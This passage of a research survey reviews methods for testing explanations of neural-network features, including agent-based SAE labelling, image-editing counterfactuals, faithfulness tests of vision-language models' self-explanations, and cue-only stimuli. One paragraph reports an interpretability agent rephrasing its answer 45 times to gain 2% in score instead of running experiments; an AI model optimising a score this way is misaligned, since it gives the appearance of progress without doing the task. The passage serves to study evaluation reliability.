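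DAFI can also search for activating words without exemplars, by placing nearly every token in the subject model's vocabulary after the marker that opens a text. For one feature in layer 18, none of the 255,994 tokens had any effect. The agent then put "Despite" before each of them, and 39 activated the feature, including "flawless", "soundness" and "reassurance". Neither "Despite" with an ordinary word nor "flawless" by itself activates the feature, so it depends on the two jointly, as in the unit B example. An explanation that mentioned only contrast or only praise would therefore have been wrong.

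An explanation can score perfectly and still leave out a large part of a feature's behaviour. In the 45 Neuronpedia exemplars for another feature in layer 18, the most prominent token was the English word "the". DAFI's search found that the feature also responded to Italian words meaning "in the", such as "nella", and to forms in several other languages. The explanation "Italian prepositional articles" then scored 100% on both coverage and rejection. But the feature's strongest response in the search was to the English token "InThe", which that explanation does not cover. The boundary prompts evidently included nothing that exposed the omission.

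To test the output explanation, DAFI changes the feature's activation in a text where the feature is already active and records which next tokens become more or less likely. A language model then judges which of these tokens fit the explanation. This can show whether a feature "about" a topic also makes the model write about that topic. Of the 215 features whose input and output explanations both passed, 70.7% had an output that differed in meaning from the input. One feature responds to "tourism" and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, which are obviously related to it. Another responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", but Liu and colleagues found no supported connection between the two.

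The 70.7% is approximate because it depends on how broadly "the same meaning" is defined. A feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "amended" counts as a mismatch, while one that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" does not. Two researchers independently classified 40 features and agreed on 70% of them. An input label can still be correct when the output doesn't match it. A researcher can use the "tourism" label to know when that feature is active, but also needs the output explanation to steer the model with it.

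### An agent that did no better

Parkhamchuk and Payne reached a less favourable result in a project for SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. They began with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for one-pass labelling, and examined its explanations of the first 50 features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They judged 19 of them, or 38%, to be failures:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described inputs when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output.
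- Three were unclear or too long.
- Two were factually wrong.

The 38% therefore doesn't measure how often explanations are rationalized. In one of the two factual errors, Delphi described a feature as responding to "short substrings" when it responds to tokens ending in "u". In the other, it attributed a feature to the preposition "on" when the feature responds to nouns related to television. Delphi didn't replace a simple cue with a familiar concept in either case, and in the second it replaced a familiar concept with a simple cue.

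Parkhamchuk and Payne then gave an agent tools aimed at these failures. The agent could examine weaker activations, write positive and negative tests, change one element of a sentence at a time, look for counterexamples to its hypothesis, and amplify or suppress the feature. It corrected the "on" label. For a feature involving recorded evidence, it wrote sentences about music videos and found that the word "video" alone was not enough to activate the feature.

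They compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability experts on 27 features. Detection is the sentence-sorting task on which the wrong French label did well. Fuzzing is a similar task of deciding whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The overall average also includes a score based on text embeddings.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Overall average | Features won |
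|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The report's summary lists scores of 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' 58% is only their detection score. On the overall average, the gap between the experts and the agent is 14 points instead of 24.

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider two possible reasons why the agent and Delphi tied. The first is that the agent may have been weak. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and lost track of early findings during long runs. Sometimes it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. In one run, it rephrased its answer 45 times to try to raise its score by 2% and did no further experiments. It seldom used the tool for changing the feature, because nothing it learned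 that way raised its score.

The other reading is that all the methods were already near a ceiling on the scores, because many features may have no short, accurate description. In support of this, the best explanation of each feature scored 91.6% on average when a single token accounted for at least half of the feature's total activation, but 76.7% when no token accounted for as much as a tenth. Parkhamchuk and Payne also treat the experts' results as weak evidence for a ceiling. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) suggests instead that some features may seem uninterpretable because most studies ask for a single-shot explanation.

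The experts' scores are poor evidence for a ceiling, because a limit on how high good explanations can score would not put them 16 points below Delphi's. Parkhamchuk and Payne also report that a simple script, which tried several labelling strategies and kept whichever scored best, outperformed both Delphi and the agent, so at least the score could still be improved.

A more likely cause is that the scoring favors short labels that are easy to apply. Delphi's explanation of one feature was "The phrase 'so far'", with a detection score of 97.5%. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. If the feature responds to those phrases too, the less complete explanation scored much higher. Parkhamchuk and Payne believe the human explanations were better, based on their own criteria and manual tests. Measuring the feature's activation on new sentences with "thus far"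 and "to date" would show which explanation of this feature is more accurate.

The type of score may also partly explain why the SPAR agent's results differ from SAGE's. SAGE had a large advantage on sentences written for the test but only a small one on existing text, where the SPAR agent had none.

### More texts or better-chosen texts

An agent that runs experiments receives more evidence than a one-pass explainer, chooses that evidence, and spends far longer considering it. Comparing the two therefore cannot show which difference produced a better label.

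SAGE corrected its label for the "can't" feature after tests with "won't" and "don't". Both words are common in ordinary text, so a passive explainer might have reached the same answer from a few existing sentences in which "won't" did not activate the feature. More exemplars of the usual kind would be less useful, since they would all contain "can't". *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that choosing negative sentences for their similarity makes it easier to falsify a label. Experiments are hardest to replace with existing text when the informative combination of words is rare, such as "Despite" followed directly by "soundness".

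In none of the four studies did a passive explainer receive the same number of texts as the agent. Han and colleagues gave the one-pass explainer the same exemplars and language model as SAGE, but not the extra test texts. InterpAgent made 13 calls to a language model for each feature and used about 17,000 tokens, while its one-pass comparison made one call and used 727. In the SPAR project, the agent had access to more evidence than Delphi but did not score higher.

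DAFI's results hint that instructions matter as well as experiments. Its first labels, before any revision, averaged 83.8% coverage and 80.4% rejection on its 100-feature comparison set. SAGE's final labels had about the same coverage but only 72.8% rejection. DAFI prompts for explicit exclusions from the start, which could explain the difference. But DAFI also keeps the best of several candidate labels, and some of its first labels may have benefited from lessons stored from earlier features, so this comparison is confounded too.

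Two controls would separate the possibilities. One passive explainer would receive as many existing texts as the agent tested, including close negatives, with their activations. If it matched the agent, the agent's own test texts would have added nothing beyond more and better examples. A second would receive the agent's own test texts and their activations all at once. If only this explainer matched the agent, the benefit would come from the texts the agent wrote, not from revising the explanation between tests. Bills and colleagues found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing their activations. That improvement, too, could come from the choice of texts, the additional evidence or the chance to revise.

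## Edits that remove the claimed concept

When an agent designs its own tests, the result depends partly on which inputs it chooses to try. A removal edit leaves fewer choices because the explanation specifies what to change. To test the label "dogs", an image editor must remove the dog but leave the fur, and this is the main difficulty.

### Searching for a change or naming it in advance

Most research on "counterfactual explanations" of image models edits pictures for a different purpose, which is to find the smallest change that switches the model's answer to a chosen alternative. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gave an early statement of this task, calling it the minimum-edit counterfactual problem. In one example, its method starts with a picture that a classifier labels a crested auklet and another that it labels a red-faced cormorant. The method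 divides the classifier's internal representation of each picture into a grid, tries copying each cell of the cormorant into each position in the auklet, and keeps the copy that most increases the probability of "cormorant". It repeats this until the classifier's answer changes. Here the method picked out the beak, so the explanation is that the classifier would have answered "cormorant" if the auklet had a beak like the cormorant's.

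Later methods have the same structure. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search as

minimize *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) < 0 and *x*′ ∈ *M*

where *x* is the original picture, *x*′ is the edited one, *d* is the distance between them, *f* is the classifier's score (positive for the original class) and *M* is the set of realistic pictures. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, still define a good result by the same requirements: the prediction changes, the picture stays plausible and the change is small.

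In a removal edit, the experimenter chooses what to remove before seeing how the unit responds. If the unit responds as strongly as before, that counts against the label. A successful search instead finds an edit that changes the model's answer, and someone then has to describe that edit. They may give a familiar but wrong description. For instance, the copied beak region might include some of the cormorant's red face, and a person would probably still call it "the beak".

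"Minimal" also has a different meaning in the search, where it refers to the smallest change that flips an answer. Bender and colleagues warn that such a change may exploit a local quirk of the classifier. For example, if a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a faint combination of unrelated pixels can flip the answer. A removal edit is minimal if it changes only one property, even if it changes many pixels because the dog fills half the picture. The editor should also have no access to the subject model. With feedback on how each change affected the unit, it might find a picture that lowers the response for reasons unrelated to dogs.

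### From a label to a measured response

For a unit in an image model, the whole test has six steps:

1. Take the claimed concept from the explanation and list the cues that usually accompany it.
2. Write an instruction that removes the concept and states which cues to keep.
3. Have an image editor apply the instruction to pictures that activate the unit.
4. Check that each edited picture has lost the concept and kept the cues.
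5. Measure the unit's response before and after the edit.
6. Make a control edit of the same size elsewhere in each picture, and compare the two changes in response.

Deleting an object also deletes any cue that is part of it, so the test cannot show which of the two a unit responds to. If the editor erases a dog and paints in the lawn behind it, the fur disappears too, and the test compares *a*(1,1) with *a*(0,0). Unit A from the invented examples responds to fur, so its activation would fall from 8.0 to 0.5, which would appear to confirm the label "dogs". Instructing the editor to replace the dog with a fur rug of the same colour would test the label properly, because the fur would remain.

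Published tests of unit labels have mostly used deletion. *LINE* (2026) removes the object named in a neuron's label with a generative model and measures the fall in activation. In one case, removing or altering a barometer reduced the response of a neuron in ResNet50. A neuron that responds to any round dial would presumably have behaved the same way. Replacing the barometer with a clock would help to show whether the neuron responds to barometers or to round dials in general. *TCNL* (2022) removes a part such as an animal's head and counts a neuron as related to that concept if its activation falls by more than the average for the layer. Unless all the activations fall equally, some neurons will meet that standard whatever the researchers remove.

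*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write more careful instructions, each specifying what to keep, what to change, how to blend in the change, and what to avoid. In one example, a model identified a man as a doctor from his stethoscope. The instruction is to keep his white coat, his posture and the hospital background, replace the stethoscope with large red headphones resting on his shoulders, and avoid any medical tubing. The edit therefore preserves the cue of wearing something around his neck, which deleting the stethoscope would have removed.

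The control edit is necessary because editors leave traces in the images they process. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a "no-op" control, an instruction to the same editor to preserve the picture. The researchers measured how far the answer probabilities of a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, shifted on 500 examples, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing an object shifted them by an average of 0.061 more than the no-op did (95% confidence interval 0.042 to 0.081) under one way of prompting, and by 0.060 more (0.028 to 0.092) when the model reasoned step by step. Reprocessing by the editor therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

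But a no-op does not require the editor to invent what was behind an object. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) reports that regions filled in this way led a captioning model to name the wrong objects or attributes, even when the pictures looked coherent, and were accompanied by localized changes inside the vision encoder. A better control for the dog would be to replace a sofa cushion of about the same size. If that lowered the unit's response by 0.4 and removing the dog lowered it by 0.9, only 0.5 could be attributed to the dog. Replacing the dog with a different dog would also help, since a unit may be more sensitive to flaws where the dog was.

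### Testing a model's explanation of its own answer

Ding and colleagues' method, explanation-driven counterfactual testing (EDCT), tests a vision-language model's explanations of its own individual answers, rather than explanations of a unit. They ask the model a question about a picture, ask it to explain its answer, and then edit the evidence that the explanation cites. In one case, a model identified a sport as rugby and cited the oval ball. The editing instruction was to replace the ball with a round soccer ball. When shown the edited picture, the model again answered "rugby" and again cited the ball's oval shape.

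The benchmark has 300 picture-question pairs. Of these, 160 come from OK-VQA, which asks about everyday scenes and requires outside knowledge. Another 80 come from the driving dataset DriveLM, and 60 come from 3DSRBench, which tests spatial reasoning. A language model (Qwen3-235B or GPT-5.2) extracts up to two cited concepts from each explanation and writes the editing instructions. FLUX.2 Max or Gemini 3 Pro Image then makes the edits in sequence, applying the second edit to the picture produced by the first.

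A language model then scores, as 0 or 1, whether the new answer fits the edited scene (*answer consistency*) and whether the new explanation relies only on evidence that is still there (*explanation faithfulness*). The counterfactual consistency score is the product of these two scores, averaged over the edits. The table gives the averages for six models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Answer consistency, one edit | Explanation faithfulness, one edit | Overall score |
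|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Every model scored lowest on spatial reasoning, where Gemini reached 0.43 and Gemma 0.22. The choice of judge affected scores more than the choice of editor. Gemini scored 0.61 or 0.60, depending on the editor, when Qwen3-235B extracted the concepts and judged, and 0.53 or 0.54 when GPT-5.2 did both.

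These scores do not measure the share of explanations that are rationalized, because the test can err in both directions. Suppose a model says that it recognized a car by its headlights but relied on the wheels. An editor removes the headlights, the model still answers "car", and it now cites the wheels. Ding and colleagues count this as a pass, since the wheels are sufficient evidence for the answer. For a unit labelled "headlights", an unchanged response to the same edit would count against the label. The earlier version of the method, in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), required the new explanation to acknowledge the change, but this would not reveal either what the first answer depended on. Ding and colleagues say that a pass means only that the test detected no inconsistency.

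A failure can also have several causes. The model that still saw an oval ball may have relied on the ball in the original picture but misperceived the new one. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) studied this kind of error by editing an essential part out of a picture and asking vision-language models whether it was present. The models often reported the missing part as visible.

A small side experiment by Ding and colleagues also points to misperception. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B how many axles a vehicle had, a question that requires no explanation, and its accuracy fell from 69.0% on original pictures to 34.5% on edited ones. Neither percentage is a whole number out of the 48 pictures they describe, so the figures apparently rest on some other count. A model that miscounts axles in edited pictures will also fail EDCT on them, even if its first explanation was honest. Asking the model directly about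 each edited detail would separate misperception from a dishonest explanation. Measuring the probability of its answer, as the study with the no-op control does, would show whether a piece of evidence influenced the model even when the answer stayed the same.

### Checking where the picture changed

Before scoring an edit, EDCT checks that it changed the right part of the picture. One model locates the object named in the instruction, and another traces its outline to make a mask, which the software enlarges slightly. After aligning the original and edited pictures, the software marks a pixel as changed if either the local structure or both the colour and edges differ enough. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it have. EDCT retries failed edits once. About a fifth of them then pass, and the rest do not count towards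 the score.

These thresholds are lenient. If the object takes up 20% of the picture, an edit could change just over a tenth of the object and nearly 30% of everything else, and still pass. The changed area outside the object would then be almost twelve times the changed area inside it. The judge could not detect this, because it is given the edit instruction and the model's answers but neither picture. If the editor gave the rugby ball a soccer ball's pattern but left it oval, the edit could pass the mask check, and a model that correctly reported an oval ball would score zero for it.

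Ding and colleagues had two people assess 128 edits. The automatic check agreed with one of them on 115 edits and with the other on 122, while the two people agreed with each other on 111. The check therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. But these figures don't separate bad edits that the check accepted from good edits that it rejected, and only the bad edits it accepted produce wrong scores.

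The mask check has a more basic limitation when the goal is to test a unit's label. It confines the change to a region but does not preserve the texture inside it, so an edit that turns a dog into a fur rug and one that turns it into a metal bucket can both pass. Raising the inner threshold would make this worse, because an edit that keeps the fur changes the region less.

Benchmarks for image editors contain some of the missing checks. *VibeEdit* (2026) has a judge check whether the surroundings are unchanged and whether the filled region continues the texture and lighting around it. This works when the cue is in the background, such as a lawn, but when the cue is fur, it rewards an editor for replacing the fur with grass. *DLEBench* (2026) penalizes any unrequested change to the edited object's shape, texture or details, which is closer to what a test for fur requires. A researcher could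 combine the two kinds of question and add one about the specific cue, such as whether fur of the same colour still covers about the same area.

### How editing errors change the verdict

The invented unit A shows how much a failed check can matter. A clean removal edit costs it only 0.9 of the 7.5 difference between furry dogs and pictures with neither dog nor fur, or 12%. Now suppose that a fraction *q* of the edits also destroy the fur. In those pictures the unit loses the full 7.5, and the average loss is

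(1 − *q*) × 0.9 + *q* × 7.5

If *q* is 30%, the average loss is 0.63 + 2.25 = 2.88, or 38% of the difference. A researcher who saw only the average would probably conclude that the label "dogs" is partly right, although the unit has not changed and the correct label is still "fur".

The opposite error occurs when the edit fails to remove the concept. Unit C has the right label, and an edit that fully removes the dog lowers its response from 8.0 to 1.0. If the dog is still recognizable in 30% of the edited pictures, the unit keeps responding to those, and the average reduction is 4.9 instead of 7.0.

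| Unit and quality of the edits | Average loss | Share of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A ("dogs" is wrong), all clean | 0.90 | 12% |
| A, 30% also destroy the fur | 2.88 | 38% |
| C ("dogs" is right), all clean | 7.00 | 93% |
| C, 30% leave the dog | 4.90 | 65% |
| C, 59% leave the dog | 2.87 | 38% |

If enough edits fail, the wrong label and the right one produce the same average drop in activation. The individual results are more informative. Unit A's activation would fall by about 0.9 in most pictures and by 7.5 in the others, where the fur would be gone. Unit C's activation would not fall in most pictures, and the dog would still be visible in those. MAIA's editor made both kinds of mistake, so a researcher reading a MAIA log would need to look at the pictures as well as the activations.

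The person who discards bad edits should not know how the unit responded to them. Otherwise, they may look hard for flaws in the pictures that contradict a favoured label and accept the rest. Discarding edits also changes the sample. If an editor can separate dog from fur only in close-ups, the remaining edits test the label only on close-ups.

The errors are also unlikely to be random. Image editors learn from pictures in which concepts and cues go together, the same correlation the test needs to break. Pan and Bareinboim give the example of a set of face images in which the older people are mostly men and the younger ones mostly women. An editor trained on it may turn a woman into a man when asked only to make her older. Similarly, an editor asked to remove a dog may tend to remove the fur as well, which makes the label "dogs" seem more accurate than it is.

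Even the wording of an instruction can introduce a side effect. *Causal-Adapter*, a 2025 paper on editing, shows an older editing method that added glasses to a man's face with one wording of a prompt for "old" but not with another. The paper treats this as a failure of control, since the same intervention should have the same effect. A unit that responds to glasses would appear to respond to age, but only in the pictures where the edit added glasses. Using several wordings for every edit would expose the inconsistency.

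### Unnatural pictures and physical effects

An edit can succeed and still produce a picture unlike anything in the subject model's training data. For example, replacing a dog that is leaping for a ball with a fur rug leaves the rug in mid-air. The unit's response might then fall because the scene is strange. *LANCE* (2023), which used edited pictures to look for weaknesses in image classifiers, had people rate each picture for realism and for the success of the edit. It also describes a plausible edit that changed a typewriter into a stapler, but removed the space bar that the classifier was supposed to recognize. *LANCE* notes that such failures can be mistaken for a real drop in performance.

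Other problems arise because objects affect their surroundings. A dog, for example, can cast a shadow, be reflected in a window and flatten the grass. *BeyondMasks* (2026), which covers object removal in video, finds that most methods remove the object but many leave its shadow or reflection behind. *DualEraser* (2026) reports a failure in which the software removed a child from a video, but the basketball the child had been handling kept moving almost exactly as before.

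When an edit removes a dog to test a label, it isn't obvious whether the dog's shadow should go too. If the shadow stays and the unit still responds, the unit may be detecting the dog-shaped shadow. If the editor removes the shadow, the edit has changed more than the dog, and a long shadow may lie mostly outside the mask, where EDCT would count the change as a mistake. A researcher could treat the shadow as another cue and make one version with it and one without. The shadow matters for the test only if the unit responds differently to the two versions, in which case the label needs to account for it.

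Physical realism can also conflict with leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 editors on 900 edits, using yes-or-no questions about shadows, reflections, deformation and other physical effects. With plain instructions, GPT-Image-1.5 scored highest, at 67% correct overall, and no editor exceeded 59% on causal effects, such as how removing an object affects the rest of the scene.

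Describing the expected result in the instruction helped the three editors tested that way, but also led to more change outside the edited area. For Bagel, an open model, accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, while a standard measure of similarity outside the edit fell from 28.4 to 15.2 decibels, meaning roughly 21 times as much squared error per pixel. Some of that extra change could be legitimate, because a corrected shadow may fall outside the area the researchers masked.

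### How reliable current editors are

Image-editing models have improved greatly since MAIA's experiments. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) compares 29 of them on 2,388 tasks. The best model scored 3.99 overall, and the best open model, Qwen-Image-Edit, scored 2.69. InstructPix2Pix, which MAIA used, scored 1.19. These overall scores include puzzles and edits that combine several pictures, which a removal test does not need. In the general category, which includes ordinary removals and replacements, the open model FLUX.2 Dev scored 4.24 for following instructions and 4.16 for visual consistency, while InstructPix2Pix scored 1.98 and 1.34.

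An edit may score high for consistency and still remove a cue it should have kept. *GIE-Bench* (2025) measures how well an editor preserves the rest of a picture by comparing both pixels and, using CLIP, content. GPT-Image-1 scored better on content, which suggests that it preserves what is in a scene better than the exact colours and textures. That is reasonable for most users, but the cues in a rationalized explanation are often colours and textures.

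None of these benchmarks measures how often an editor removes a named concept and keeps a named cue, so a researcher has to estimate that rate for each label by inspecting a sample of edits. The sample has to be fairly large. If 3 out of 50 edits lost the fur, the estimated failure rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%. For unit A, which responds almost entirely to fur, a 2% failure rate would raise the average loss from 0.9 to about 1.0, and a 16% rate would raise it to about 2.0, more than a quarter of the whole difference.

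## Stimuli that carry only the cues

A researcher can start with a picture of fur alone, such as a close-up of a pelt that fills the frame, instead of taking the dog out of a picture and trying to keep the fur. This cue-only stimulus supplies *a*(0,1) without editing. But the picture may look unlike anything in the subject model's training data, and it may still contain part of the concept.

### Textures, silhouettes and backgrounds

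*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested four image classifiers with cue-only pictures. All four were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters. The researchers collected 48 texture images in 16 categories, such as a patch of elephant skin, and 160 pictures of whole objects on a white background. They also turned the objects into black silhouettes, which keep the outline but lose the texture. One of the networks, ResNet-50, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 81.4% when shown only elephant skin. All the networks did much worse than people on silhouettes.

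These results are weaker evidence for a reliance on texture than they seem. The researchers kept only the texture images that all four networks classified correctly, so the networks' success on them was guaranteed. For manufactured objects, the "texture" was often many copies of the object, such as bottles standing side by side, which a network could recognize by their shape. The silhouettes are a problem because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, CNNs cope badly with kinds of image they never saw in training.

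Their main experiment therefore used 1,280 more natural-looking images in which the two cues disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time. When they trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose to 81%, so the preference for texture depended heavily on the training data.

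Backgrounds are another cue that a researcher can present alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and covered each object with tiles copied from its surroundings. Random guessing among the nine classes would give 11.1% accuracy. They also pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

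| Model and training data | Background only | Object, same-class background | Object, random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, nine classes | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| ResNet-50, all of ImageNet | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| EfficientNet-b0, all of ImageNet | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |

EfficientNet-b0 did hardly better than guessing on backgrounds alone, but it lost 11.9 points when the background came from a random class, twice as much as the ResNet-50 with the same training data. A researcher who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the model ignores backgrounds. A background that is not enough to produce an answer can still change the answer when an object is present. This resembles joint dependence, which a cue-only stimulus cannot detect. However, models trained on all of ImageNet may have named things outside the nine classes, which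 would lower their scores on backgrounds alone.

### Texture or local shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the cue-conflict experiment of Geirhos and colleagues on three grounds. First, the transferred "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline. Second, the texture covered the whole picture while the shape occupied only part of it, which gave the texture more weight in a network that adds up local evidence. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

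Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead. They cut 800 pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture, or removed the colour. A 3×3 grid mainly destroys the overall outline, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

| Viewer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
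|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A picture of a dog cut into a 6×6 grid and shuffled is close to a cue-only stimulus, because the fur and its colour remain but the dog is in 36 pieces. The basic ResNet-50 kept only 27.6% of its accuracy on pictures shuffled this way, so texture and colour were seldom enough for it to classify them correctly. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. But the shuffle also adds straight edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network much as silhouettes do.

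Comparing the columns is riskier, because the treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left 52% of the texture, whereas the 6×6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. Smoothing might have lowered accuracy further if it had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it. They also suppressed two cues at once, which gives a more direct comparison. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained and close to zero when only colour remained.

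Part of the disagreement is about how to define texture and local shape. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which can include small shapes such as the bottles. Burgert and colleagues would count many of those shapes as local shape. One group could therefore label a unit that responds to short curved edges "fur texture", while the other could label it "local shape".

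Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture and those trained on medical images depended more on colour. A result about everyday photographs may therefore not hold for other kinds of image.

### Images evolved for face neurons

Researchers can also search for a stimulus that excites a unit and then check whether it contains the claimed concept. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, did this with face neurons, cells in a monkey's visual cortex that fire more for faces than for other objects. Their program, XDream, showed the monkey artificial images, recorded a neuron's response to each and used the results to evolve images that excited it more. One neuron fired 64 spikes per second above its resting rate for the final images, compared with 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces. For other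 objects it fired slightly below its resting rate.

Face neurons responded about as strongly to 39 images evolved for them as to photographs of faces. But when people described these images in one word, only 4% of the answers were "face", and the most common answer was "monkey" (14%). XDream's image generator cannot produce realistic photographs, so the researchers also converted real photographs of faces into its style. People described those as "face" (30%), "man" (20%) or "woman" (13%), so the style alone does not explain why they saw so few faces in the evolved images.

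The one-word answers are hard to interpret, since someone who writes "monkey" may well have seen a monkey's face in the image. Bardon and colleagues therefore also had people choose between categories and rate how face-like each image was. The images evolved for face neurons scored low, though somewhat higher than those evolved for other neurons. The researchers conclude that face neurons respond to visual properties that often occur in faces, not to the category itself. However, the judges were people and the neurons belonged to monkeys, which might see faces where people do not. The search can also show that the label "faces" is wrong without supplying a better one.

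Later studies suggest what a better label might be. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports that when face neurons respond to objects that look like faces, they respond mainly to individual parts and local features, which need not be arranged like a face. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes recordings in which the neurons first responded to faces and objects alike, then quickly switched to details of faces such as the distance between the eyes. If the neurons do switch in this way, "faces" could be a poor label for a neuron's early response but a better one for its later response, and a single firing rate per image would not reveal the difference.

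### Choosing candidates for "reasoning features"

A similar case arises in language models. Some SAE features respond more strongly when a model works through a problem in writing than they do to ordinary text, and several research groups have called them reasoning features. But written reasoning often contains phrases such as "wait", "let me" and "first, I need to". Ma and colleagues tested whether the features respond to the reasoning, which is the claimed concept, or to these phrases, which are the cues.

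The researchers took reasoning text from s1K-1.1, which contains written-out solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and General Inquiry, which contains written-out reasoning on a wide range of questions. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of general writing. They took 1,000 texts from each source, limited each text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in it. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the standardized difference in activation between reasoning and ordinary text, and kept the top 100 as candidates.

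Ma and colleagues did this for 14 main configurations, each combining one layer of a model with one collection of reasoning text. The candidates' average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they do separate the two kinds of text. But a page of worked mathematics differs from general writing in subject, tone and use of "I" as well as in reasoning. They took this selection method from the earlier work to test the candidates it produces.

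A feature that tracks reasoning in general should be a candidate with both collections. In the six Gemma-3 layers that the researchers compared, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates were the same for both. This suggests that much of the selection reflects the style or subject of a particular collection.

The 64-token limit may add to the problem. An appendix describes it as truncation, which would normally keep only roughly the first 50 words of each text. Writers announce their plans in the opening, often before doing any of the work. A feature that responds when a writer notices a contradiction halfway through might never have become a candidate.

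### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

To measure the cue effect, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate was most active, on average, in the reasoning texts. They then inserted tokens into ordinary text in eight versions of the test, each with 500 altered texts and 500 unaltered ones. Some versions inserted three of the top ten tokens at the beginning, scattered through the text, in place of random words or as a comma-separated list. Others inserted sequences of two or three tokens, or a token with the words that usually precede it.

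Each feature's class depended on the version with the largest effect:

- *Token-driven*: *d* of at least 0.8, with *p* below 0.01.
- *Partially token-driven*: *d* from 0.5 up to 0.8, with *p* below 0.01.
- *Weakly token-driven*: *d* from 0.2 up to 0.5, with *p* below 0.05.
- *Context-dependent*: a smaller or statistically insignificant effect.

The table shows how many features out of 100 had a large effect (*d* of at least 0.8) and how many had any effect that the researchers counted (*d* of at least 0.2).

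| Model and layer | Mathematics: large | Mathematics: any | General: large | General: any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 17 | 54 | 79 | 47 | 83 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 23 | 45 | 33 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 27 | 38 | 75 | 29 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 17 | 58 | 90 | 46 | 79 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 22 | 63 | 90 | 47 | 78 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | 66 | 89 | 39 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | 46 | 77 | 25 | 59 |

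Across these 14 configurations, 45% to 90% of candidates responded to a few inserted words, but only 23% to 66% had a large effect. Of all 1,400 candidates, 74% responded and 44% had a large effect. Ma and colleagues report the 45% to 90% range for 22 configurations, but it holds only for these 14. In the appendices, the share that responded falls to 43% in two configurations with the older Gemma-2 models, where only 1% to 8% of features had a large effect. It rises to 95% and 96% where the researchers chose candidates by other measures.

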